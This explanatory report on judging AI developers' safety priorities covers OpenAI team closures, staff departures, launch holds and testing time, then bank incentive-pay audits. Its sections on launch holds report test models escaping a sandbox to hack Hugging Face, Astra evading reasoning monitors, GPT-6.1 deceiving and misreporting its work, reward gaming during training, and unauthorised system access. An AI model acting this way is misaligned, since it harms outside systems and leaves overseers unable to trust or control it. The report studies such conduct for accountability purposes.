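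The safety arrangements Google DeepMind described in 2025 relied on committees. Its co-founder Shane Legg led an artificial general intelligence (AGI) safety council that made recommendations, and the chief operating officer co-chaired a separate council that reviewed the company's work. These facts don't show whose view prevails when a council wants to delay a launch and Google doesn't. To compare Meta and xAI on the same terms, we would first need to identify who is in charge of frontier safety at each company and whom that person reports to.

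### What happens when a team closes

OpenAI has closed or broken up several groups whose work concerned the risks of advanced AI.

| Team | Date | What happened to its people and work |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | May 2024 | Some members left and others joined teams with similar projects |
| AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Its leader resigned and other departments absorbed the team |
| Mission Alignment | Early 2026 | All seven employees moved to other teams |
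| Preparedness | July 2026, though OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team | Separate leaders took responsibility for each kind of risk |

Some would not count Mission Alignment among the four. The Next Web and Gizmodo describe it as the successor to Superalignment, but Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* says that the team's job was to promote the company's mission. By that description, closing it ended little or no safety research. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned about five months later, which suggests that the new title was not much of a promotion.

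The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team and given the work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team, and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. In both accounts, different people are in charge of different risks, so the dispute is mostly about whether to still call them a team.

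Companies have good reason to spread specialists across teams. The Next Web points out that warnings sent to a central risk team can sit without anyone acting on them. A biologist who works beside the engineers building a model can see a problem earlier and explain it to the people able to fix it. But once she leaves the central team, her new manager may care more about the launch date than her old one did, and a year later she may be spending half her time on product work. Without the central team, regulators and colleagues also lose the one leader they could hold responsible for the whole assessment.

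OpenAI's Superalignment team shows that both can happen after the same decision. Kokotajlo, a strong critic of OpenAI, said that some of the remaining members had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. Because he had no reason to make the company look better, this is good evidence that OpenAI did not end all of the work, though it does not show how much survived.

After the Preparedness reorganisation, OpenAI still slowed down its next model in August because of the model's hacking abilities, so the company could still act on a warning. But the first weeks are a poor test of a reorganisation's effects, because the same specialists are still there and remember the old procedures. It would be better to compare the team's projects, compute and staff time before the change with those a year later.

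### How many safety staff have left?

The best-known estimate of these departures comes from Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people at the company had been working on AGI safety and that months of departures had left only about 16 by August. He described those who left as "individually giving up".

Whether 14 departures is a lot depends on what share of other researchers left over the same period. If 20% did, we would expect a group of 30 to lose six people, and 14 would be striking, but at 40% we would expect 12. Kokotajlo was also estimating from outside the company, and he said he could not speak to everyone's reasons. His figure leaves out people working on the safety of OpenAI's current models, whose numbers may have grown.

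No frontier developer publishes retention figures that compare safety staff with other employees. Without such figures, a list of departures can't show whether safety staff leave at a higher rate. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists seven leaders who left or announced their exits in July and August. Four of them, Heidecke, Achiam, Agarwal and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had worked on safety, ethics or the company's mission. The other three were the second-in-command, the former chief operating officer and the chief revenue officer. One source told Axios that the company was clearing out underperforming leaders, and another linked the changes to Brockman's plan to win more business customers.

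So OpenAI was replacing its leadership generally, and other areas lost people too. Four out of seven is still a large proportion for a small part of the company, but Axios included a passage specifically about safety departures, so its list may overrepresent them.

### Why they leave

A resignation is evidence about a company's priorities mainly when the person left because of them. Leike said publicly that he did, and Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth to be free to speak. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches, is a more recent case. *OpenAI安全团队持续地震！负责人离职，三名员工因泄密被开* (程, 2026) reported on 3 October 2026 that Robinson had not explained his departure. The Atlantic published an essay by him the same day. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wrote that AI companies are not being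 "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush between launches leaves too little room for care.

Robinson argued that releasing models and fixing the problems afterwards "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the models become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). A board could check this by asking how many serious problems OpenAI found after launch, and how many of them more testing would have caught. OpenAI said that it keeps improving its safety measures.

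Miles Brundage's resignation from OpenAI in October 2024 (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*) is harder to classify. Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team, gave limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, a criticism that applies equally to its competitors.

Moves to a rival are ambiguous too. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led alignment work, left for Anthropic in August 2024. Six months later he left Anthropic for a start-up founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. An outsider who reads the first move as a judgement that Anthropic was more serious about safety would have to read the second as a judgement against Anthropic. Scandinaro went from Anthropic to OpenAI, probably for a bigger job. At least seven researchers left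 OpenAI for Meta in 2025, when Meta was reportedly offering huge signing bonuses, so money is an obvious explanation for some of those moves.

Some safety staff were fired. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers for allegedly leaking information (Woo and Palazzolo, *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*). One, Leopold Aschenbrenner, was on a safety team, and the other had spent time on one. In October 2026 the company dismissed three more researchers. Its spokesperson told CBS News that an investigation had confirmed they broke company policy (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that all three worked on safety and that OpenAI accused them of sharing information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing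 confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

Any company may dismiss people who give away its secrets, including safety researchers. But if OpenAI only warned product staff for similar breaches, its dismissal of safety researchers would look like punishment for raising concerns. Its disciplinary records would show whether it treated both groups alike. Even if it did, the dismissals may have made other safety staff more nervous about talking to outside experts.

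### Who gets heard

Safety researchers who resign with a public warning get far more attention, sometimes including an essay in The Atlantic, than those who leave for personal reasons such as moving nearer their parents. Someone who counts departures from news stories will therefore overestimate how common it is to leave in protest.

Counting protests also penalises developers that hire many worried people. Suppose each safety researcher has a 2% chance of resigning publicly in protest in any year. A developer with 200 safety researchers should expect four protests a year, and a developer with ten should expect one every five years. The second developer would have a cleaner record only because it employs fewer people who might object. A fairer measure is the number of protests per hundred safety staff, though few outsiders know how many safety staff a company has.

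Surveys of current employees have the opposite problem. Suppose 16 of a team's 30 members, or 53%, say in a survey that managers take safety seriously. If the 14 who disagree then resign, the next survey will show 100%, although nobody has changed their mind and the managers have done nothing differently. This survivorship bias makes staff surveys less reliable at a company that has recently lost many safety staff.

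Tenure figures can also mislead when a company has hired quickly. If a company grows from 500 people to 4,500 without losing anyone, its first 500 employees make up only 11% of the staff, and all of them are among the longest-serving. So when Robinson described himself, after three and a half years at OpenAI, as among its "longest-tenured employees", that doesn't by itself show that people leave quickly.

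A board can avoid most of these distortions by choosing a past date and listing everyone who was doing safety work then, including people who have since left or changed teams. It can record where each person is now and what share of their time still goes to safety, then do the same for capability researchers who were at the same grade on that date. For Preparedness, the natural date is June 2026, the month before the reorganisation. If most of the people on that list are still testing for catastrophic risks in the summer of 2027, with at least as much compute and as many colleagues as before, OpenAI's claim that it did not disband the team will look right.

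## What launch delays does a developer accept?

Safety staff have real influence only if the company will sometimes hold a product back because of what they find. A safety hold is a decision to delay, limit or stop training or release because of a safety concern. It is strong evidence of a company's priorities when the company chose it and accepted losses while rivals advanced, because few companies with other priorities would do the same. Many delays have other causes. Software is often late, a company short of chips may have to limit a launch anyway, and a government can order a model off the market.

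To judge a hold, an outsider needs five facts:

- The planned date, which shows whether the product was late at all, or already late for another reason.
- The stated reason, and whether the company gave it before anyone asked.
- The length, measured separately for each thing that stopped, since a company can pause one training run and continue ten others.
- The revenue or lead over rivals that the company gave up.
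- What changed before release. If the company eventually launches the same model with the same safeguards, the hold did little for safety.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. On 7 August, OpenAI found that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in another model, Astra. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help.

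On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety, and work on customer products continued. The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and Astra came out on 3 September.

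Astra's release therefore came 27 days after the first warning, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of that was delay. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted at the time that the release date was unclear. The launch was delayed by about three weeks if OpenAI had planned it for mid-August, but may not have been delayed at all if the plan was September.

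The cost is just as uncertain, because OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Experts told Fortune that investigating the Hugging Face breach probably used between $4 million and $15 million of compute, but that is a different expense, and a small one for a company preparing a trillion-dollar listing. OpenAI's competitors Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the week Astra appeared, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

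The government does not seem to have forced the delay, since a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of it. But OpenAI's own framework required it to pause, and breaking a published rule just after its models had hacked another company would have been embarrassing. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. So a company that cared only about its staff, reputation and listing might also have paused for two weeks.

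Those motives are a weaker explanation for the longer hold on the largest run. In August OpenAI said it wanted more evidence of alignment before it went ahead. In September it gave a narrower reason, the safety and security of the training environment, so outsiders can't tell whether it waited for that evidence.

Astra was safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in several ways. It refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. In tests designed to tempt the models into attacking nearby systems instead of solving their assigned task, Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also restricted access to Astra's most advanced hacking skills. But it attributes Astra's better alignment to several long-running projects, some of which changed the earliest stage of training, so much of the improvement would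 probably have happened without a pause.

OpenAI launched Astra even though it was worse than Sol on one safety property. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control than Sol over its written reasoning, which monitors check for signs of trouble, and that it could sometimes evade those monitors. OpenAI defends the launch by saying that it found the problem mostly by instructing the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke fewer safety rules overall.

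### What the 20% pays for

The 20% overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring applies only to the inference compute that it monitors. If the monitored work takes up 30 of a company's 100 units of compute, monitoring uses another 6 units, or 6% of the original total. This share grows as monitoring covers more work. In September OpenAI extended the system to all customer use in which Astra operates tools, and Constantin reports that it will not charge customers for the overhead.

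Monitoring may be better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than the pause. The pause ended after two weeks, while monitoring is what CSET calls an installment cost, which OpenAI has to keep paying after the publicity fades. An auditor could return in a year and check whether the company had narrowed the monitoring to save chips. But OpenAI also has a commercial reason to keep monitoring, because it could lose customers and face lawsuits if a model broke into other companies' systems.

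### A cancelled launch

In September, OpenAI cancelled a more definite launch, the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its own work inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and describing what it had done.

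This case has a planned month, a specific reason and a named product. The company made its decision just before its developer conference, when a new model would have been useful. The next model, GPT-6.2, has a system card (a safety report) dated 17 November, so customers waited between two and seven weeks longer for an upgrade.

The cancellation still has a commercial explanation. An assistant that misreports its work is a bad product, and many customers would have complained. OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, so it had a new flagship to sell. Holding back a model because of a danger that customers never notice, such as help with biological weapons, would be stronger evidence of the company's values.

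### Anthropic's holds

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations to help them secure their software, and released a safer version for general use in June. In a reply published in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei counts the delay among the safety decisions that were "very costly to us commercially".

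The stated reason has some outside support. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage at finding them was unclear. The cost of the delay is harder to establish, because Anthropic is usually short of chips and could earn money by running other models on those not serving Mythos to the public. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees that the items on Amodei's list were costly, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations left the company no choice. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing the revenue it expected from an April launch.

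Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed several internal holds, most of which had not been public.

| When in 2026 | What Anthropic stopped or undid | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| February | Part of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning, after the model showed signs of gaming its rewards | Three days of training lost |
| April | Changes to the environments in which it trains its models | About a month |
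| Spring | Most new product features, while about 150 product engineers worked on security, reliability and privacy | Until each team met set criteria, which most had done by early summer |
| After July | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, and longer for some |

The last hold followed incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The earlier holds came before those incidents, and Anthropic did not publicise them at the time, so self-interest explains them better than a wish to impress outsiders does. A model that games its rewards is less useful, and the theft of Anthropic's models would hurt its business. The April freeze still led to repairs, as Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of its training environments and put those back into use only after fixing them.

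These disclosures also complicate the comparison with OpenAI, because a company that announces no holds may still have made some. On 14 August Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Two and a half weeks later it revealed that it had paused some training after the July incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) contrasts the two statements. They are compatible, since the first was about the models' growing abilities and the pauses gave Anthropic time to install monitoring and strengthen its test environments. Even so, someone who compared the companies in mid-August would have thought that only OpenAI had slowed down.

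### When the government decides

On 12 June the White House ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to NTD's *Anthropic Abruptly Disables 2 Claude Models* (2026). Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes customers' frustration. The models returned on 1 July.

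Anthropic's compliance with the order is not evidence of its priorities, because any developer would have had to obey. This holds even though Anthropic lost 19 days of sales while its rivals kept selling, which on cost alone would seem a better signal than many voluntary holds. Anthropic also cut off Americans, which the order did not require, but perhaps only because it had no quick way to check its users' nationality.

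Government involvement may also make later delays harder to interpret. Developers now face a voluntary federal review before releasing their most advanced models. If a company expects a review to take 30 days, it can announce three weeks of extra safety testing during that period without delaying the launch further.

### How long do developers test?

The best-known evidence against OpenAI concerns launches it did not delay. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a May launch date, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful. A member of the testing team told the paper that a week had been enough to complete the tests, though it was not the best way to work.

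The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days to assess models, compared with months for earlier ones. Testers of GPT-4 had about six months, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

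Automation can make up for lost time, but how much depends on what the tests are looking for. Suppose testers would find a certain flaw once every 30 days on average. The chance that they find it within t days is

1 − e^(−t/30)

Testers have an 86% chance of finding the flaw in 60 days, but only a 21% chance in seven. If automation lets them do five times as much each day, they can do 35 days' worth of testing in seven days, which raises the chance to 69%. To match the 60-day test in seven days, they would need to work almost nine times as fast.

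Some tests can't be sped up. A study of whether a model helps beginners plan a laboratory procedure, for example, takes as long as the beginners need. Some flaws also appear only in ordinary use. In July 2026 OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a model, trained for long tasks, that employees had begun to use in a limited internal trial. The employees noticed failures that the existing tests had missed, so OpenAI suspended access and built new tests. The suspension probably did the company little harm, since no customer was waiting, but it is a good argument for trying a model internally before release.

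OpenAI's recent schedule leaves little room for long tests. It released GPT-6 Astra in early September, planned GPT-6.1 for October and released GPT-6.2 in mid-November. OpenAI could test each model for six months only by testing several at once. Its published overview of Astra's safety includes many results but not the number of days that testers had with the final version. It would be more useful than a count of days to know which planned tests the staff had not finished by the launch, and who decided to go ahead without them.

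### Late safety reports

Several developers released models in 2025 without first publishing a safety report. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published the first model card for it, a short document on the model's abilities and risks, about three weeks later. Google said the first release had been experimental. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a safety report in August. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

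A developer that releases a model on time but not the report on its tests has probably treated the launch date as fixed and the report as optional, because writing the report takes far less work than building the model. The developer may still have run the tests. It may want to see how a limited release goes before it writes up the results, although calling a release experimental is a weak excuse when millions of people can use the model. Some findings are also too dangerous to publish.

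Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model. OpenAI published its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra on the day of the launch. Same-day publication is better for the public than a late report, but it is weaker evidence of OpenAI's priorities than it would have been in 2025, because the law now requires the company to publish something. The lapses at Google and xAI happened more than a year ago, before the law took effect, so a fair judgement of either company would start with its 2026 releases.

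### Promises to stop

A company can decide how much delay it will accept before it knows which product will be delayed. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to require it to pause or delay training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's safety controls, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Anthropic removed that requirement in February 2026. In the new policy, the company argues that the world could end up less safe if one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards.

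This argument is sound in some circumstances. Let a be the amount by which a hold lowers the chance of a disaster caused by the company's own model. Let p be the probability that the hold costs the company its lead, and b the amount by which the chance of a disaster rises if a less careful rival leads instead. The hold reduces the overall risk when

a > p·b

If a is 1.5 percentage points and b is 5, the company should hold the model back when p is below 30% and launch when it is higher. Nobody can measure these numbers well, and an executive who wants to launch can always assume a high p. Each developer can also regard its rivals as less careful, in which case they all continue. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer of 2026 and neither visibly lost its place at the frontier, which suggests that p is low for holds of a few weeks.

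Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed the change among reasons to doubt that Anthropic differs much from its competitors. He also objected that the company had created a separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on how it uses models internally. Amodei defends both decisions as necessary for flexibility. He may be right that a rigid rule would sometimes require a pointless pause, but flexibility also makes the company harder to check. Under the old policy, an outsider who learned that a model had become too capable for its safeguards could ask why training had not stopped, whereas Anthropic can now answer that it judged stopping would not have helped.

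The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also has an escape clause, which allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

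These conditions are stricter than a right to match competitors, and outsiders could examine any adjustment because it must be announced. But if every developer promised only to be somewhat safer than the least careful one, that company would in effect set the standard for all of them. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so a board or regulator should compare the new clause with the old one.

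Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, welcomed the summer's pauses but said the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of case-by-case decisions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). If companies stated in advance which test results would stop a launch, their delays would also be easier to interpret, because outsiders could count how often a company got such a result and launched anyway.

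### Is a hold wasted if a rival gets ahead?

Anthropic held back its first model in 2022. If Amodei is right that the company lost the lead in consumer AI as a result, the delay is good evidence of what it valued then. The delay may not have made anyone safer, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT anyway and the race Anthropic might have hoped to avoid began within months.

A delay can still be useful to a company that falls behind. The company may fix a fault that would have harmed its own customers, or develop a safeguard that others copy. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, argued in August that pacing means developers giving themselves "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard, however long that takes. By her test, a three-week delay that fixes a serious fault is more useful than a six-month delay in which nobody improves the model, whether or not a rival catches up.

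Amodei wrote in his reply to Calvin that Anthropic's attempts to raise standards across the industry are "hugely more effective" when it is at the frontier, and that he has learned this repeatedly. An executive who believes this will accept fewer delays that threaten the company's lead, even if he cares about safety as much as he did in 2022. Anthropic's decisions about Mythos are therefore a better guide to its next launch than its decision to hold back a model four years earlier.

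## How do bank supervisors audit incentives, and has it worked?

Before the financial crisis that began in 2007, bank supervisors paid little attention to bonuses. They knew that paying loan officers by volume leads to bad loans, but they relied on each bank's credit department to reject them. This worked less well once banks traded complicated products whose losses could take years to appear. A trader could count the expected profit from a ten-year contract as income in the first year, collect a bonus on it and leave before the contract lost money.

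In 2009 the Financial Stability Forum, an international group of financial authorities that became the Financial Stability Board later that year, set out the case for examining pay in its *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices*. The Forum warned that risk-takers with strong enough incentives could overwhelm, evade or capture the controls meant to restrain them. Boards had treated pay and risk as unrelated, and most looked closely only at the pay of top executives.

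The Forum doubted that banks would fix this voluntarily, because a bank that changed its bonuses on its own could lose staff to competitors. Its nine principles therefore applied to all major banks. Under them, boards should oversee pay throughout the firm and protect the independence of control functions. Pay should reflect every type of risk, shrink after bad results and arrive late enough for risks to show. Banks should disclose their practices, and supervisors should act on what they find.

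### How an audit works

Examiners start by identifying the employees who could do serious damage. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Sound Incentive Compensation Policies*, which US bank regulators adopted together in June 2010, covers senior executives and individuals such as traders with large position limits. It also covers employees on similar pay schemes, such as loan officers, who could do serious damage only as a group. At this stage examiners disregard the bank's safeguards, so a team that arranges risky deals counts even if an independent department has to approve each one.

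They then work out what determines each person's pay, including the measure (revenue, number of sales, rank among colleagues), the period it covers, and whether the employee can manipulate it. For example, a trader whose bonus depends on profits at 31 December has a reason to take large risks in December.

Supervisors mainly check whether a bank pays less for riskier work. Suppose two loan officers each bring in $1 million of revenue this year, and the bank expects to lose $250,000 on the first officer's loans and $750,000 on the second's. A bonus of 10% of revenue gives each officer $100,000. If the bank subtracts expected losses before calculating the bonus, the first officer gets $75,000 and the second gets $25,000.

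When a risk is too hard to estimate in advance, the bank can defer part of the bonus until the results are clear, and cancel that part if they are bad. It can also measure performance over more than one year, or make bonuses rise more slowly with sales. The guidance recommends that large banks test a new pay plan on invented scenarios before adopting it, to see whether pay would fall when it should.

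Examiners also check how banks pay staff in control functions. A risk manager whose bonus depends on the profits of the traders she oversees has a reason to approve their trades. Some banks had removed that link but still asked business managers to comment on risk staff in annual reviews, and those comments could affect the risk staff's pay.

Finally, examiners compare the written policy with what the bank paid. They need records of individual decisions, including who lowered a bonus and why. If employees still receive close to their maximum bonus after results much worse than expected, the plan isn't restraining them.

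### What the Federal Reserve found

In late 2009 the Federal Reserve began applying these tests to 25 large banking organisations, 16 of them American. More than 150 officials read internal documents and the banks' own assessments, met executives and directors, and looked closely at trading and mortgage units in several banks. The Federal Reserve published the results in *Incentive Compensation Practices* (2011).

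At the start, no bank had a well-developed way to adjust bonuses for risk. Many already deferred bonuses, but few reduced the deferred amount if the work turned out badly. No bank had systematically identified the employees whose pay could affect its risks. When the banks did, many of the largest found thousands or tens of thousands of such employees.

By October 2011 the banks were deferring more than 60% of senior executives' incentive pay on average, usually for three years. But the Federal Reserve found that paying the deferred part in shares did little to restrain people below the top level. A unit manager may reasonably expect other units' profits to offset her losses and keep them from moving the share price. To affect her decisions, the bank has to tie her deferred pay to her own unit's results.

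Most of the banks could also claw back pay, but usually only after misconduct, a breach of company policy or a correction to the accounts, so they could rarely do it over a decision that was honest but reckless.

The review changed how banks designed their pay plans, but it could not show that the banks took better risks as a result, since many of the new plans had been in place for a year or less. The Federal Reserve concluded that every bank had more to do. It also kept the results for individual banks confidential, so investors and customers could not tell which banks had the worst incentives.

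### Sales bonuses in Britain

The UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA) was more concerned with harm to customers than with banks' losses. Between September 2010 and September 2011 it examined how 22 banks, insurers and investment firms paid their sales staff. According to the FSA's *Risks to customers from financial incentives* (2013), 20 of them had schemes that made mis-selling more likely, and in six cases the risk was significant. Of the 20, eleven were not managing the risk properly and five had some shortcomings, leaving four with adequate controls. The FSA referred one firm to its enforcement division.

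At one firm, staff who sold enough insurance could multiply their bonus for the whole month by up to eight. Suppose each sale normally earned £10 and the full multiplier applied from the 50th sale. An employee would earn £490 for 49 sales and £4,000 for 50. The 50th sale would be worth £3,510 to her instead of £10, so she would have a strong reason to sell that policy to someone who didn't need it. The FSA thought it very unlikely that any firm could control the risks of such a scheme.

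Salaries could have the same effect. Another firm moved advisers between salary bands every quarter according to their sales, and the top band paid more than three times as much as the bottom one. The FSA looked at advisers who were about to drop a band and found that several had made a lot of sales at the end of the quarter, some to relatives. One rushed through six sales in the last few days.

An auditor of an AI developer could look for similar thresholds. A team that loses its entire bonus if a model ships on 1 October instead of 30 September is under much more pressure in the last week of testing than a team whose bonus shrinks a little with each week of delay. The auditor could then check whether the team had skipped or shortened tests just before the deadline.

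The firms in the review agreed to make changes, and some stopped basing bonuses on sales volume. The Financial Services Consumer Panel had warned the FSA in *GC12/11 Risks to consumers from financial incentives* (2012) not to use guidance as a substitute for swift and effective supervision. In 2014 the FSA's successor, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reported that the large retail banks had replaced or substantially changed their schemes, but that about one in ten firms with sales teams still seemed to have high-risk schemes without proper controls. The threat of punishment probably helped, since the FCA had fined two banks in the Lloyds group £28 million over their sales incentives in December 2013.

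### Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo was one of the 25 banks in the Federal Reserve's review. In September 2016, five years after the review's results came out, it agreed to pay $185 million to settle investigations into its sales practices. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*, the bank had pushed thousands of employees to open as many as 2.1 million accounts that customers never authorised.

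Wells Fargo's independent directors hired a law firm, which conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents, and they published the findings in the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017). The sales problems were in the branch business, which Carrie Tolstedt had run since 2007. Her team set sales goals for every region and branch, raised them each year, and expected only about half the regions to meet them.

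The bonuses were small. In early 2012 a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn $250 a quarter, and one who made 13 could earn $800. According to their records, employees who left over misconduct seldom mentioned bonuses as a motive. They talked about fear of losing their jobs and pressure from managers, some of whom checked sales several times a day. An auditor who read only the bonus plan might not have investigated further.

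Promotions rewarded the same behaviour. Employees who sold a lot became managers while still inexperienced, and then judged their own staff by sales. Pam Conboy took Arizona from last to first in the regional sales rankings within two years. Witnesses said she or some of her subordinates encouraged bankers to sell customers duplicate accounts they didn't need. Tolstedt held Conboy up as a model, and the bank sent other regional leaders to study her methods. The bank dismissed Conboy for cause in 2017.

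The bank dismissed mainly junior staff. It dismissed about 5,300 employees for sales violations between January 2011 and March 2016, but only nine people senior to a branch manager left because of such an investigation between 2011 and 2015. When the chief executive, John Stumpf, learned that the branch business was dismissing about 1% of its staff each year for these violations, he took it as a sign that the other 99% were behaving properly. The directors pointed out that the 1% included only the people the bank had caught.

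The bank also tracked a useful measure of the damage, the share of new accounts that customers had put money into. This share fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012 as the sales goals became harder to meet. It rose above 95% by 2016, after the bank had eased its goals and watched sales practices more closely. Some employees had faked this funding by moving customers' money between accounts, but the measure still showed the trend.

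In 2012 an internal team told Tolstedt's managers that the way they rated employees was causing misconduct. Its leader recommended that they stop raising sales goals and consider changing the bonus plan. The managers lowered the goals slightly for 2013 but didn't change the sales thresholds in the bonus plan until 2014. Wells Fargo had adopted a policy on incentive risks in 2011, but the branch business remained mainly responsible for designing and reviewing its own plans.

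The risk function was too weak to intervene. The branch business had its own risk officer, who answered mainly to Tolstedt. The bank's chief risk officer relied on that officer for information and could do little more than try to persuade Tolstedt to act. In May 2015 a board committee asked how many people the branch business had dismissed in total. Managers put the number at about 230, although the business had dismissed 1,327 people for sales violations in 2014 alone.

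The bank's decisions about managers' pay were the clearest warning. For 2014, the heads of risk and human resources recommended no reductions over the sales problems. A year later, they recommended cutting incentive pay by 1% to 3% for some managers in the branch business. A manager with a $200,000 bonus would have lost at most $6,000. The bank had for years dismissed roughly a thousand junior employees annually over the sales problems, but it did not take a noticeable amount of money from the managers who set the goals.

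After the scandal became public, the directors imposed much larger penalties, taking more than $180 million from executives, including about $69 million from Stumpf and $66 million from Tolstedt. Of those two sums, the bank had already paid out only $28 million, all to Stumpf. The rest was shares and options that it could cancel, which shows how much easier it is to punish executives later when their pay is deferred.

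The directors had a reason to blame the managers. Before the findings came out, a firm that advises shareholders had recommended voting against 12 of the bank's 15 directors (Fox Business, *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*). Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, argues that the directors largely ignored their own central role. They did admit that they should have centralised the risk staff earlier, demanded more detailed plans and pushed harder for Tolstedt's removal.

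The Federal Reserve didn't publish its assessment of Wells Fargo, so outsiders can't tell whether its examiners missed the problem or the bank ignored them. Examiners may have missed it because the 2010 guidance applies to employees who can expose a bank to material risk, and it gives tellers as an example of staff who probably can't. A fake account with no money in it costs a bank almost nothing, so an examiner looking for threats to the bank's survival had little reason to worry about branch staff. The FSA's approach, which began with harm to customers, would have been more likely to catch the fake accounts. An audit of an AI developer should also start with harm to outsiders.

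### Does changing pay change behaviour?

Field experiments have shown that the way loan officers are paid affects their lending. Sumit Agarwal and Itzhak Ben-David studied a trial in which a large American bank moved some of its small-business loan officers from a fixed salary to pay that depended partly on how much they lent. These officers approved nearly a third more applications than colleagues who stayed on salary. Their loans were also larger and defaulted over a quarter more often.

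In an experiment published in 2015, Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper asked 209 Indian loan officers to judge real past applications whose outcomes the researchers already knew. Some officers earned a bonus for every loan they approved. Others earned a bonus only if a loan they approved had been repaid, and lost money if the borrower had defaulted. The second group examined applications more carefully and made more profitable decisions. The first group also rated the same loans as less risky, so the bonus seems to have affected their judgement of risk as well as their choices.

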